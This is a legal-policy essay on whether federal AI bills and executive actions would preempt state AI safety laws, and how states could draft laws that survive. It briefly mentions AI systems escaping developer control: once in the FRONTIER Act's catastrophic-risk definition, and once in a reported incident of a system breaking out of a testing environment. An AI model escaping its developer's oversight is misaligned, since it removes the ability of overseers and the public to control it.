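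That phrase carries little legal weight without a statute, as two disputes over California meat laws show. A clause in the federal meat inspection statute bars states from adding to its requirements for slaughterhouses. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court relied on that clause to strike down a California ban on selling meat from animals that could not walk. The pork industry had no such clause to rely on when it challenged another California law, which banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs. It argued that the law interfered with interstate trade and lost in 2023, although nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states.

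The FCC has the hardest task under the order because Congress gave it power over communications by wire and radio, and a company that trains a model does not obviously provide them. After *Loper Bright*, courts would not defer to the FCC's view of its authority. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the FCC's preemption efforts, and that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order.

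Neither the Commerce Department's list of state laws it considers onerous nor the FTC's policy statement could displace any state law. The list would bind nobody, and the policy statement would be an agency's opinion about state law, like the FDA preamble that the Court gave no weight in *Levine*. The FTC would also have to persuade judges that a developer deceives its customers by obeying a state law on AI outputs, even though the developer is free to tell customers what the state requires.

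The federal threat to withhold broadband money gives a state a reason to repeal an AI law even if no court would strike it down, although the state could argue that only Congress may attach such a condition to the money. The administration has also lobbied Republican allies in Florida and Utah directly, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). If a legislature drops a bill in response to such pressure, courts have no law to review.

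### The Colorado case

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Trump's order singled it out for criticism. In April 2026 xAI sued to stop the law, and the Justice Department joined the case.

The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution, which limits how governments may treat people differently by race or sex, and did not argue that federal law displaced Colorado's. It said Colorado's law required companies to guard against unintended differences between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

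The Justice Department had good reason to avoid arguing preemption against state AI laws, since it had no federal AI statute to cite. Its equal protection argument did not require one, but that argument would not work against a law like SB 53, which does not mention race or sex. xAI took a similar approach in California, challenging the state's training data law on free speech and property grounds.

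Colorado's legislature ended the dispute by replacing the law with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and more business-friendly. The administration got much of what it wanted, but without a ruling on the department's argument, it did not establish that federal policy overrides state AI law.

### Orders, voluntary tests and government contracts

An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. It can bind anyone else only if the Constitution or a statute gives the President that power. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills by executive order, even during a war, because neither gave him that power. No statute lets the President cancel a state's AI law, and he cannot order an agency to use a power that Congress withheld from it.

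In 2026 another executive order called for a voluntary programme, headed by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' offensive cyber capabilities before release. Passing such a test places no federal requirement on the developer that could conflict with a state's later demand for better safeguards.

Bullock describes how, on 12 June 2026, the administration used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Because that order rested on a statute, it would have displaced a state rule that required Anthropic to keep serving everyone. But when export officials leave another model unrestricted, they have not decided that it is safe for domestic users.

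One defence, for products that companies build for the government, displaces state law without a statute. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned after a crash because he could not open the escape hatch. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal law displaces state design claims against military contractors if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers it knew of but the government did not.

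*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that protections written for military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail. That seems possible for a model the Pentagon specifies in detail, but it is much less likely for a commercial chatbot it buys ready-made, because Pentagon officials would not have chosen the feature that caused the harm.

### From a moratorium to a floor

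The bills differ most in which state rules they would bar. No bill text published so far would require a federal official to approve each model before release.

| Proposal | Federal approval | State rules barred | State rules saved | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, for ten years | General laws | Air fares |
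| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Licences for auditors, not for models | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | General laws; rules on activities after deployment | Slaughterhouses |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Registration without review; outside assessment of the largest developers | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | General laws; rules for companies that deploy AI; child protection; states' own use | Cars |
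| Senate draft, September 2026 | Power to block unsafe models | State AI laws, extent unpublished | Unpublished | Drugs and approved devices, if review is compulsory |
| FRONTIER Act revision and SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Awaiting bill text | Awaiting bill text | Stronger state laws | Federal minimums, such as brake standards |

#### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing, for ten years, "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decisions. Hung (2026) objects that this went far beyond uniformity, because it barred state laws whether or not they conflicted with federal ones. Congress would have put no federal safety rule in their place. The nearest precedent is the airline statute, which barred states from regulating fares so that competition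 would set them. Competition can reasonably set prices, but it is a poor substitute for rules about harm to people who are not customers.

The Senate rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. The vote does not show that the Senate opposed all preemption, since Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading Senate supporter, voted with the majority once it was clear that the provision would fail.

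Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose amendment removed the moratorium, later published the first text for a broad federal framework. MultiState reports that the text covered consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property, and faced serious obstacles in both chambers.

#### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as a discussion draft in June. The 269-page draft also covered subjects such as workforce training and AI literacy, as *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) notes.

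Frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as they do in California. Federally licensed private auditors would have assessed how well the developers controlled catastrophic risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would have supervised the system with $100 million a year. Because no official would have approved models, developers could not have claimed that the government had found their models safe.

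The draft would have protected developers through its preemption clause, which barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development included training, fine-tuning, and deciding before release whether a model was safe enough. States could still have enforced general laws and rules on "post-deployment activities".

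No existing federal statute uses the words "specifically regulating". Bullock places them between "relating to", which would be much broader, and "expressly regulates", which would cover only laws that name the forbidden subject. He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Court did in *Harris* when it held that California's sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses and that states could otherwise avoid the federal clause by careful wording.

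On that reading, the draft would have displaced the three frontier laws, Texas's ban on developing certain systems, California's training data law and even Colorado's new SB 189. State laws on children's chatbots would have been in doubt. They regulate companies that operate chatbots, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and retraining counts as development.

The Roll Call article *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would displace some state laws and "federalize" others. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the federal minimum would become a maximum. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the draft "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026).

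Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules on audits and frameworks that no state could match. The department would need years to build the necessary expertise, so he wants Congress to start early. But he would not pass the draft as written. He thinks its greatest harm would be to prevent the stronger laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029 as the risks became harder to deny.

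That objection seems decisive against the broad clause. Three years is a long time in AI, even if it is short for a preemption clause, and Congress could easily extend the clause. Bullock also suggests displacing only state laws on audits, transparency and incident reporting, the subjects the federal law would actually cover.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan took nearly that approach in July, when they and four colleagues introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a shorter bill about catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers a single incident in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without human control or escapes its developer's control.

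The duties would increase with a developer's size, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- **Every frontier developer**, meaning one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, would also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
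- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

Registration would be compulsory but would involve no judgment about safety. A large developer would file its name, address, owners and contact details, and pay a fee. This is closer to pesticide registration under the 1947 system, which the government could not refuse, than to the modern kind that protected Monsanto.

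The licensed organisation would examine much more. It would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which resembles the FDA's test for drugs. But it would be a private firm that the developer hired, and the bill does not make a favourable assessment a defence to anything. A developer could still show the assessment to a jury, as Bayer did with the EPA's reviews.

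The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals after new findings. Anyone who broke an order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The design resembles car safety law, with its self-certification and recalls. A decision not to suspend a model would probably not block a state claim, just as the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards did not block one in *Sprietsma*.

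##### What the FRONTIER Act would bar

States could not "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification related to it, and reports of safety incidents to governments. The second area includes any state certificate or approval related to catastrophic risk that a developer would need before releasing a model.

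The word "new" makes it unclear whether the clause covers existing state laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but a state could argue that an obligation already in force when Congress passes the bill is not new. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours the bill, also describes it as taking precedence over "new state laws". Developers would answer that "new" means additional to federal law, and that a ban on enforcing laws must reach existing ones. Developers probably have the better reading, but judges who apply a preemption clause by its plain wording, as in *Franklin*, need not accept a sponsor's summary. If "new" means additional, a state could still enforce a duty identical to the federal one, as patients can with parallel claims.

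The clause on incident reports would block more state requirements than the federal reporting duty would replace. It covers safety incidents involving "an AI model", but only frontier developers would have to report to the Commerce Department. A state might therefore be unable to make the developer of a smaller model report a serious failure, even though the developer would not have to report it to the department either. The SELF DRIVE Act would at least replace the state crash reports it displaced with a national database.

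The bill's timing creates another gap because its bar on state rules has no delayed start and would apply as soon as the bill became law. Registration would begin a year later, and the largest developers would have up to a year to hire a licensed assessor after the Commerce Department licensed one with room to take them on. Illinois would therefore be unable to enforce its audit rule even if federal assessments had not begun.

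##### What it would save

States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers. They could regulate companies that deploy AI, protect children from AI systems and control their own use of AI. An attorney general could therefore sue a developer for lying to customers, and an injured person could probably sue for negligence. The protection for general laws would be stronger than the one patients relied on in *Riegel*, which came from an FDA regulation, because Congress would put this one in the statute.

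The savings clause does not fully protect those state powers. It provides that nothing "in this section" limits them, but the emergency orders are in a different section. A developer could still argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that a particular state claim obstructs the federal scheme. The argument would be strongest if the Secretary had examined a danger and ordered a specific safeguard, and a jury then decided that the developer should have used a different one.

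Some state rules would fall between the bar and the savings clause. Suppose a state made it illegal to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. That law would target developers, so the savings clause would not protect it. But it would require no disclosure, audit or report, so the express bar would not clearly cover it either. A developer challenging the law would have to rely on implied preemption and argue that Congress left such decisions to the Secretary. The state would have a fair chance of defeating that argument. It could answer that the bill makes emergency orders the exclusive means for federal officials to act against such risks, and does not mention states. It could also cite the sponsors' summary, which describes the bar as matched to the functions that the Act occupies.

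California's protection for whistleblowers would probably also survive, because the bar covers disclosures and reports by a developer, not by its employees. That matters because the FRONTIER Act dropped the June draft's whistleblower provisions. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical essay, calls them the draft's "best-thought-out provision". Bullock thought they were inadequate because they covered only reports of federal law violations, which California employees could already make safely.

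##### Who could enforce it

State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and assessments, and could sue for breaches of the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Receiving these documents would make it easier to gather evidence before a lawsuit, a problem that *Cuomo* left unsolved. The reports might be heavily redacted, though an attorney general could ask the Commerce Department to review redactions in the assessments.

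However, a state's suit would have to stop if the U.S. Attorney General sued the same developer over the same violations. It could resume only if the federal suit ended without a binding resolution of the merits, so a weak federal settlement might end the state's case too. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the June draft included the same power to halt state suits.

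The bill would protect licensed assessors much better than developers. Assessors would be "immune from suit and liability" under state and federal law if a catastrophe followed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. A plaintiff would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence in federal court, and could not demand documents until the judge had ruled on a motion to dismiss. An assessor that followed the federal rules could not be found to have committed misconduct. The immunity is worded in the terms that Judge Nguyen contrasted with Section 230, and the definition of misconduct comes from the same emergency medical products statute.

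The case for this immunity is that few firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But immunity removes the threat of lawsuits, one of the main reasons for an assessor to be strict with a paying customer. Congress addressed a similar fear in the nuclear industry with insurance and capped liability, so victims could still collect compensation. Victims of an AI catastrophe could still sue the developer.

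##### Support and opposition

Supporters from both parties wanted a single rule that would apply only to the largest companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) reports that Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, preferred uniform safety standards to "a fifty-state patchwork". Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Representative Suhas Subramanyan, a Democrat, called the bill imperfect but wanted one "that can actually pass this Congress".

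*Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the bill would displace named state laws even though the federal duties replacing them might not survive court review. The risk is real because a court could strike down those duties but leave the bar on state rules in place, and developers would then be bound by neither the federal duties nor the displaced state laws. Congress could avoid this by making the bar depend on the federal duties remaining in force.

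The FRONTIER Act is still much better for states than the June draft. It replaces most of what it takes from them with a stronger federal version, and it leaves them nearly all their ordinary tools for responding when people are hurt. Its disadvantages come mainly from the gaps described above, which a few changes to the text could close.

#### The Senate draft

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have considered a draft bill that would override state AI laws. Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat involved, led the talks. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the federal government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge that decision in court.

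*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week, but they had published no text by 14 September. They disagreed about who should test models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test them.

That disagreement matters for state lawsuits as well as for safety. If government experts had to test every advanced model before release, a developer could argue that the government had examined the danger and accepted it. If the law also barred "different or additional" state requirements, that defence could be as strong as Medtronic's in *Riegel*. If officials could block a model but did not have to review it, their failure to block it would be much weaker evidence for that argument.

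Representative Ted Lieu has proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a released model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

#### The November proposals

On 16 September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders. It asked for mandatory standards set by the government, independent evaluations, and a federal floor that states could exceed. It argued that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

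Two proposals announced on 19 November would let states keep stronger laws. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, announced the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

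A federal floor would set only a minimum standard, like the brake standards mentioned in *Geier*, and would reverse the position in the July bill. Illinois could keep an audit rule that went further than the federal one, and New York could require faster incident reports.

Developers could still dispute which laws are "stronger". A state might require more frequent audits but allow less qualified auditors, or require faster but less detailed reports. A state law could also conflict with a deliberate federal choice even if federal law sets only a floor, as Honda's victory showed. How much of this risk remains will depend on the final wording.

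Supporters of a single national standard fairly object that under a federal floor, the strictest state could in effect set the rule for everyone, because a developer trains one model for the whole country. This is a serious problem if the state's rule specifies how to train a model, but a minor one if it requires an extra report, which is most of what existing state laws do.

### Prospects after the elections

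The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. That leaves very little time for a Senate draft without agreed text or for proposals that were still summaries in late November.

The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections makes a broad bar on state AI laws less likely. Democrats are not united against preemption, since Trahan and Peters accepted some of it in July. But the Senate usually needs 60 votes to pass a contested bill, so supporters of preemption already needed Democratic help. They can now expect to have to accept more federal safety rules in return.

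Trump could veto a federal law that keeps every stronger state rule. He remains President until January 2029, and his March framework asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development at all. The most likely compromise is therefore something like the July FRONTIER Act, which would displace a narrow list of state duties and provide a real federal replacement for each. Another serious AI incident could change this quickly, as happened in April, when the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan to work with Obernolte.

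Delay favours the states for now. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January, and a developer a state sues under them will have to base its defence on existing law.

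## Ways to write state AI harm rules that survive a federal defence

Legislators writing state AI laws today have to guess which federal statute, if any, a developer will later cite as a defence. No design would survive everything Congress might pass, but each of the designs below has some support in past cases, and a state can combine several so that a developer has to defeat each one.

### General duties, including the duty not to deceive

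A state law that applies to every business and never mentions AI is hard to portray as AI regulation. The best legal authority for relying on such laws comes from two cigarette lawsuits.

In 1983, Rose Cipollone, a smoker who later died of lung cancer, and her husband sued three cigarette companies under New Jersey law. Congress had required a warning on every packet, and since 1969 it had also barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of cigarettes that carried it. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this clause barred claims that advertisements after 1969 should have contained clearer warnings. But seven justices would have let the family sue over lies about the dangers of smoking. Justice Stevens wrote for four of them that such a claim enforces "the duty not to deceive", which applies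 to every seller and is not based on smoking and health.

The Court applied this reasoning in *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), by five votes to four. Smokers in Maine sued under the state's general law against unfair trade practices. They alleged that Philip Morris sold cigarettes as "light", with "lowered tar and nicotine", although it knew that people compensate by inhaling more deeply. The company argued that the FTC had tolerated these terms for decades, but the Court found no federal policy that authorised them. Justice Thomas, in dissent, would have judged the claim by its effect, which he thought was to regulate what cigarette companies told people about health.

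A state could use the same argument against a developer that advertised its model as having passed a test it had failed. The argument is weaker if the federal clause lacks limiting words like "based on smoking and health". In *Riegel*, the Court refused to exempt general tort duties from preemption merely because they applied to all products. Three weeks before *Cipollone*, in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines, Inc.* (1992), the Court had stopped state attorneys general from using general consumer protection laws against misleading air fare advertisements, because the federal clause covered anything "relating to" fares.

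Adding AI-specific provisions to a general law can also weaken it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would preserve general laws only if they "do not target artificial intelligence developers". If a state added a special penalty for AI companies to its consumer protection statute, a developer could argue that the Act does not preserve that penalty.

General duties give the state no information in advance. An attorney general has to discover a lie before acting on it, and a developer that says nothing about safety may not be deceiving anyone.

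### Duties that match federal ones

A state can copy a federal duty into its own law and attach its own remedy. *Bates* and *Jones v. Google* support this approach, and the California Supreme Court's *Farm Raised Salmon Cases* (2008) show how it works. Shoppers accused grocery chains of selling farmed salmon without disclosing the added colouring that made it pink. Federal law barred states from adopting labelling rules on this subject that differed from the federal ones. California had adopted an identical rule, so the court let the shoppers sue under it, although the federal statute gave them no right to sue.

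Duties owed only to a federal agency are the riskiest for states to copy. Under *Buckman*, a state suit for misleading federal testers would probably fail. A suit for failing to send the state a separate report has a better chance, because the state is enforcing a duty owed to itself. But copying federal duties doesn't help in a field that Congress has reserved entirely for federal regulation. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state crime that punished immigrants for breaking federal registration rules, even though the state law required nothing more than federal law did.

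California uses a related design. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are similar to or stricter than the state's own standards. A developer that complies with a designated federal rule has a safe harbor under state law. The clause is in the part of SB 53 on incident reports, so the developer must still publish a safety framework. A developer that chooses the federal route and breaks the federal rule also breaks California law, which gives the attorney general something close to a parallel claim.

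New York's RAISE Act has a similar clause. The state office in charge must revoke a federal rule's designation if the rule no longer qualifies, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI. This protects the state if a federal agency weakens its rule after the state has accepted it.

These clauses make it harder for a developer to argue that it can't obey both governments, or that duplicate paperwork obstructs a federal programme. They don't defeat an express bar on state reporting rules, because the state duty still exists. They also work only if officials use them. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. One of those choices is which federal documents to accept.

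A state that matches its rule to federal law cannot require more than federal law does. A state that adopts a federal rule by reference can also lose its own rule when the federal one is repealed. The California and New York clauses avoid that loss because the state's standard applies whenever no acceptable federal one exists.

### Redress after harm

Federal licensing schemes most easily displace state permission requirements, as in *Rice*. A state that seeks damages or penalties after harm occurs can cite *Silkwood* and *Cuomo*.

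New York's RAISE Act contains one rule of the more vulnerable kind. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a required share, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. It must renew the statement at least every two years. New York could keep the filing duty but impose a penalty for failing to file instead of barring the developer from operating. The state would receive the same information, and the rule would look much less like a licence.

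This design fails where Congress has barred state "requirements", as in *Riegel* and *Monsanto*.

The design also gives up prevention, and its deterrent effect depends on the company's ability to pay. Character Technologies, the chatbot company, went bankrupt while still facing suits over children's deaths. The damages from an AI catastrophe could exceed the assets of a much larger developer. A state could require developers to carry insurance, but that would again impose a condition in advance.

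### Rules on use, not model development

A state can regulate what a lender, school or clinic does with AI and leave model training to federal law. The pesticide statute divides authority in roughly this way, since states may restrict a pesticide's sale and use but may not change its label. *Pacific Gas* also supports this approach, because California could decide whether it wanted more nuclear plants without regulating how to build them safely.

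The main threat is *Harris*, the slaughterhouse case. If courts followed it, as Bullock expects, the June draft would probably preempt any "use" rule that companies could comply with only by changing how they train models. A drafter can test for this by asking whether a business that bought the model from someone else could comply. A lender could comply with a rule that a person must review every loan an AI system refuses. To comply with a rule that the system must never make an arithmetic error, it would have to get the developer to change the model.

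The boundary is hard to see even for a bill's sponsors. A list from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) includes California's SB 942 among the laws the June draft would partly displace. That law requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark generated images, audio and video, which many people would call a rule about a product's output.

The FRONTIER Act would preserve state rules on companies that deploy AI only if those rules impose no substantive obligations on developers over training, evaluation or release. Its definition of a developer excludes a company that is "solely" a deployer. The largest laboratories both train models and run the chatbots built on them, so they could claim to be developers even when a state regulates only the chatbot. The state could answer that a rule on, say, labelling a chatbot's advertisements imposes no duty about training.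 The clause preserving child-protection laws has no such condition, so states would have more freedom in writing those laws.

Rules on use can't cover dangers that arise before anyone deploys a model, such as the theft of a model or its escape from the developer's control. They also move the burden onto businesses that usually can't inspect or fix the model.

### The company's own published commitments

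A state has a good answer to a preemption defence when it holds a company to a promise the company broke. In *American Airlines, Inc. v. Wolens* (1995), members of a frequent-flyer programme sued in Illinois after the airline restricted how they could use miles they had already earned. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred their claim under the state's consumer fraud statute but not their claim for breach of contract, because the contract claim held the airline to its "own, self-imposed undertakings". Stevens had reasoned similarly about written warranties in *Cipollone*.

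SB 53 uses this idea by making it a violation for a large developer to break its own safety framework. But California also requires the developer to publish that framework, so the promise is not wholly voluntary. That could matter because in *Northwest, Inc. v. Ginsberg* (2014), the Court barred a customer's claim that an airline had breached its duty of good faith by expelling him from its frequent-flyer programme. Minnesota law imposed that duty whether or not the parties agreed to it. Under a broad federal clause, California would have its best case over promises that a developer was not required to make, in an advertisement or a contract with a customer.

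The attorney general can enforce only what the company promised. A developer that expects lawsuits over its framework has a reason to write a vague one, and xAI's "barebones" document shows how little a company can promise. A state could require the framework to contain minimum safeguards, but those would then be state requirements rather than the company's own promises.

### Conditions on state purchasing

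A state that buys AI systems can choose its suppliers, as other customers do. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld a condition that a state agency had set for its contractors, in *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors*, usually called *Boston Harbor*. The Massachusetts agency was running a $6.1 billion project to clean up the harbour, and it required every contractor to accept a union agreement that included a ten-year promise not to strike. Federal labour law bars states from regulating this kind of bargaining, but the justices unanimously held that the agency was acting as a customer that wanted its construction work done on time.

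Seven years earlier, in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould Inc.* (1986), the Court had ruled the other way, also unanimously. Wisconsin refused to do business with companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. The state argued that it was only spending its own money, but the Court held that Wisconsin was using its purchases to punish conduct that federal law already dealt with. Massachusetts lost a similar case in 2000 over its refusal to buy from companies that did business in Burma.

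The two cases depend on whether the condition concerns the work the state is paying for. A state that buys a tutoring chatbot for its schools could require tests of how the chatbot responds to a suicidal child. If the state refused to buy office software from any company whose most powerful model lacked an outside safety audit, an excluded developer would cite *Gould*. The FRONTIER Act would preserve state rules on buying and using AI, but a court might still decide that a blacklist based on a developer's other products was regulation, even if the state called it a purchasing rule.

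Purchasing conditions protect only the people affected by the AI systems a state buys, unless a developer chooses to sell the same compliant product to all its customers. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract.

### Separate parts and stated purposes

A state should expect to lose part of its law and write the rest so that it works without that part. In *Rice*, Illinois lost nine powers but kept those over contracts and securities. If a court strikes down one part of a state law, it decides under state law whether the legislature would have wanted to keep the rest, so it helps to include a severability clause saying that it would. It helps more to make the parts work independently, each with its own definitions and penalties.

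The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds provisions to three legal codes. It puts the whistleblower protections in the Labor Code, next to rules that bind all employers, and the developers' duties in the Business and Professions Code. A court could therefore strike down the developers' duties and leave in place the whistleblower protections, which look like employment law. *English* supports treating the two differently, since a nuclear worker's claim survived there in a field closed to states.

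Legislative findings can help for a similar reason, since California's economic justification saved its nuclear moratorium. SB 53 sends incident reports to the state's emergency office, and California could plausibly say that it needs them to prepare for disasters, whoever supervises AI. The findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* address safety more directly, declaring that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". That sentence might help an injured person who sues for negligence in New York. But if Congress ever barred states from regulating AI safety, a developer would quote it as proof of the law's forbidden purpose.

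Legislative findings can't save a law that directly controls a company's safety decisions, as New York learned in *Holtec*. Vermont's search for "another word for safety" shows the danger of inventing findings. A legislature does better to state the real purpose of each part of a law separately, and to drop any part whose only purpose is one federal law forbids.

### What Congress could write

A carefully written federal floor would make most of this drafting unnecessary. Congress could limit disputes about which law is "stronger" by telling courts to compare one duty at a time. A state that required faster incident reports would then have the stronger reporting rule, even if its audit rule were weaker.

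A clause making federal approval no defence needs more exact wording than Congress has used before. Under the pesticide statute, registration is no defence to an offence under that statute, but this did not save Durnell's claim under Missouri law. The car statute's clause does cover tort claims, but Honda still won through implied preemption. An AI statute could close both gaps by stating that passing a federal test neither defeats a state claim for harm nor preempts it by implication. Congress could still give developers a benefit for passing by letting them use the result as evidence.

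Congress could remove a lot of uncertainty with two other sentences. The first would rule out field preemption, as Dodd-Frank does for consumer finance. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would have a federal office help agencies develop voluntary practices for AI. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) expects this to let agencies occupy the whole field. That seems unlikely while the practices stay voluntary, but an express sentence would settle the question. The second sentence would restore for AI the presumption against preemption that *Franklin* abandoned. Jung reports that Anthropic wants preemption "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority".

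Congress can also let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, as the FRONTIER Act would. Developers could not argue that federal law preempts these suits. The suits would be more useful if a federal case over the same violations did not halt them, and Congress could let the states join that case rather than stopping their suits.

Expiry dates on federal bars have a mixed record of protecting state rules. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the bar and made it permanent in 2016. A condition might work better than a date. For example, the bar could apply to a developer only while a federal rule on the same subject binds that developer. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them, and a developer no longer covered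 by the federal duties would still be protected from the state ones.

Finally, a company that hides a danger from federal testers should lose any protection their approval gives it. Michigan tried this. From 1996, it barred most injury suits over FDA-approved drugs unless the company had withheld information from the agency or misled it. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether *Buckman* let a state court find that the company had done so, and in 2008 the Supreme Court split four to four on the question. Michigan repealed the protection in 2023. Congress could avoid the same dispute by stating that state judges may decide whether a developer withheld information.

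The FRONTIER Act gets this wrong for assessors. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an assessor's licence if the assessor's plan proved materially misleading. But the assessor would keep its immunity for earlier assessments, because that immunity depends on having held a licence at the time of the assessment.

### One accident under four federal statutes

Suppose an AI model passes a compulsory federal test in March 2028, and a water company starts using it to control chemical dosing. In May a sensor fails, the model keeps adding chlorine, and 40 customers need hospital treatment. The federal testers had checked whether the model would help someone attack a water system, but not how it responds to broken equipment.

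The state requires developers to report within 72 hours any serious injury linked to their models. This developer already knew of two similar failures but reports nothing. The attorney general sues for penalties, and the injured customers sue for negligence. The outcome of both cases depends on which federal statute the test came from.

| Imagined federal statute | State duty to report | Customers' negligence suit |
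|---|---|---|
| Bars state requirements "different from or in addition to" federal ones | Displaced, unless it matches a federal duty | Displaced if the developer had to release the model exactly as tested |
| Creates a licence, with no clause on state law | Survives | Survives if the developer could have fixed the model without permission |
| Gives a federal office "exclusive jurisdiction" over frontier models | Probably displaced | Probably survives |
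| Sets a floor | Survives | Survives, unless it conflicts with a deliberate federal choice |

Under the first statute, the 72-hour deadline is an additional requirement even if federal law gives developers 15 days and the developer could easily meet both. The state could still penalise the developer for missing the federal deadline if it had copied that deadline into its own law. If the federal office approved a particular version and forbade unapproved changes, *Riegel* would probably defeat the customers' claims. If it only compared the model with older ones, the customers could rely on *Lohr*. The testers' failure to consider broken sensors would help them little, because the Sprint Fidelis patients lost their claims over fractures that doctors discovered only after approval.

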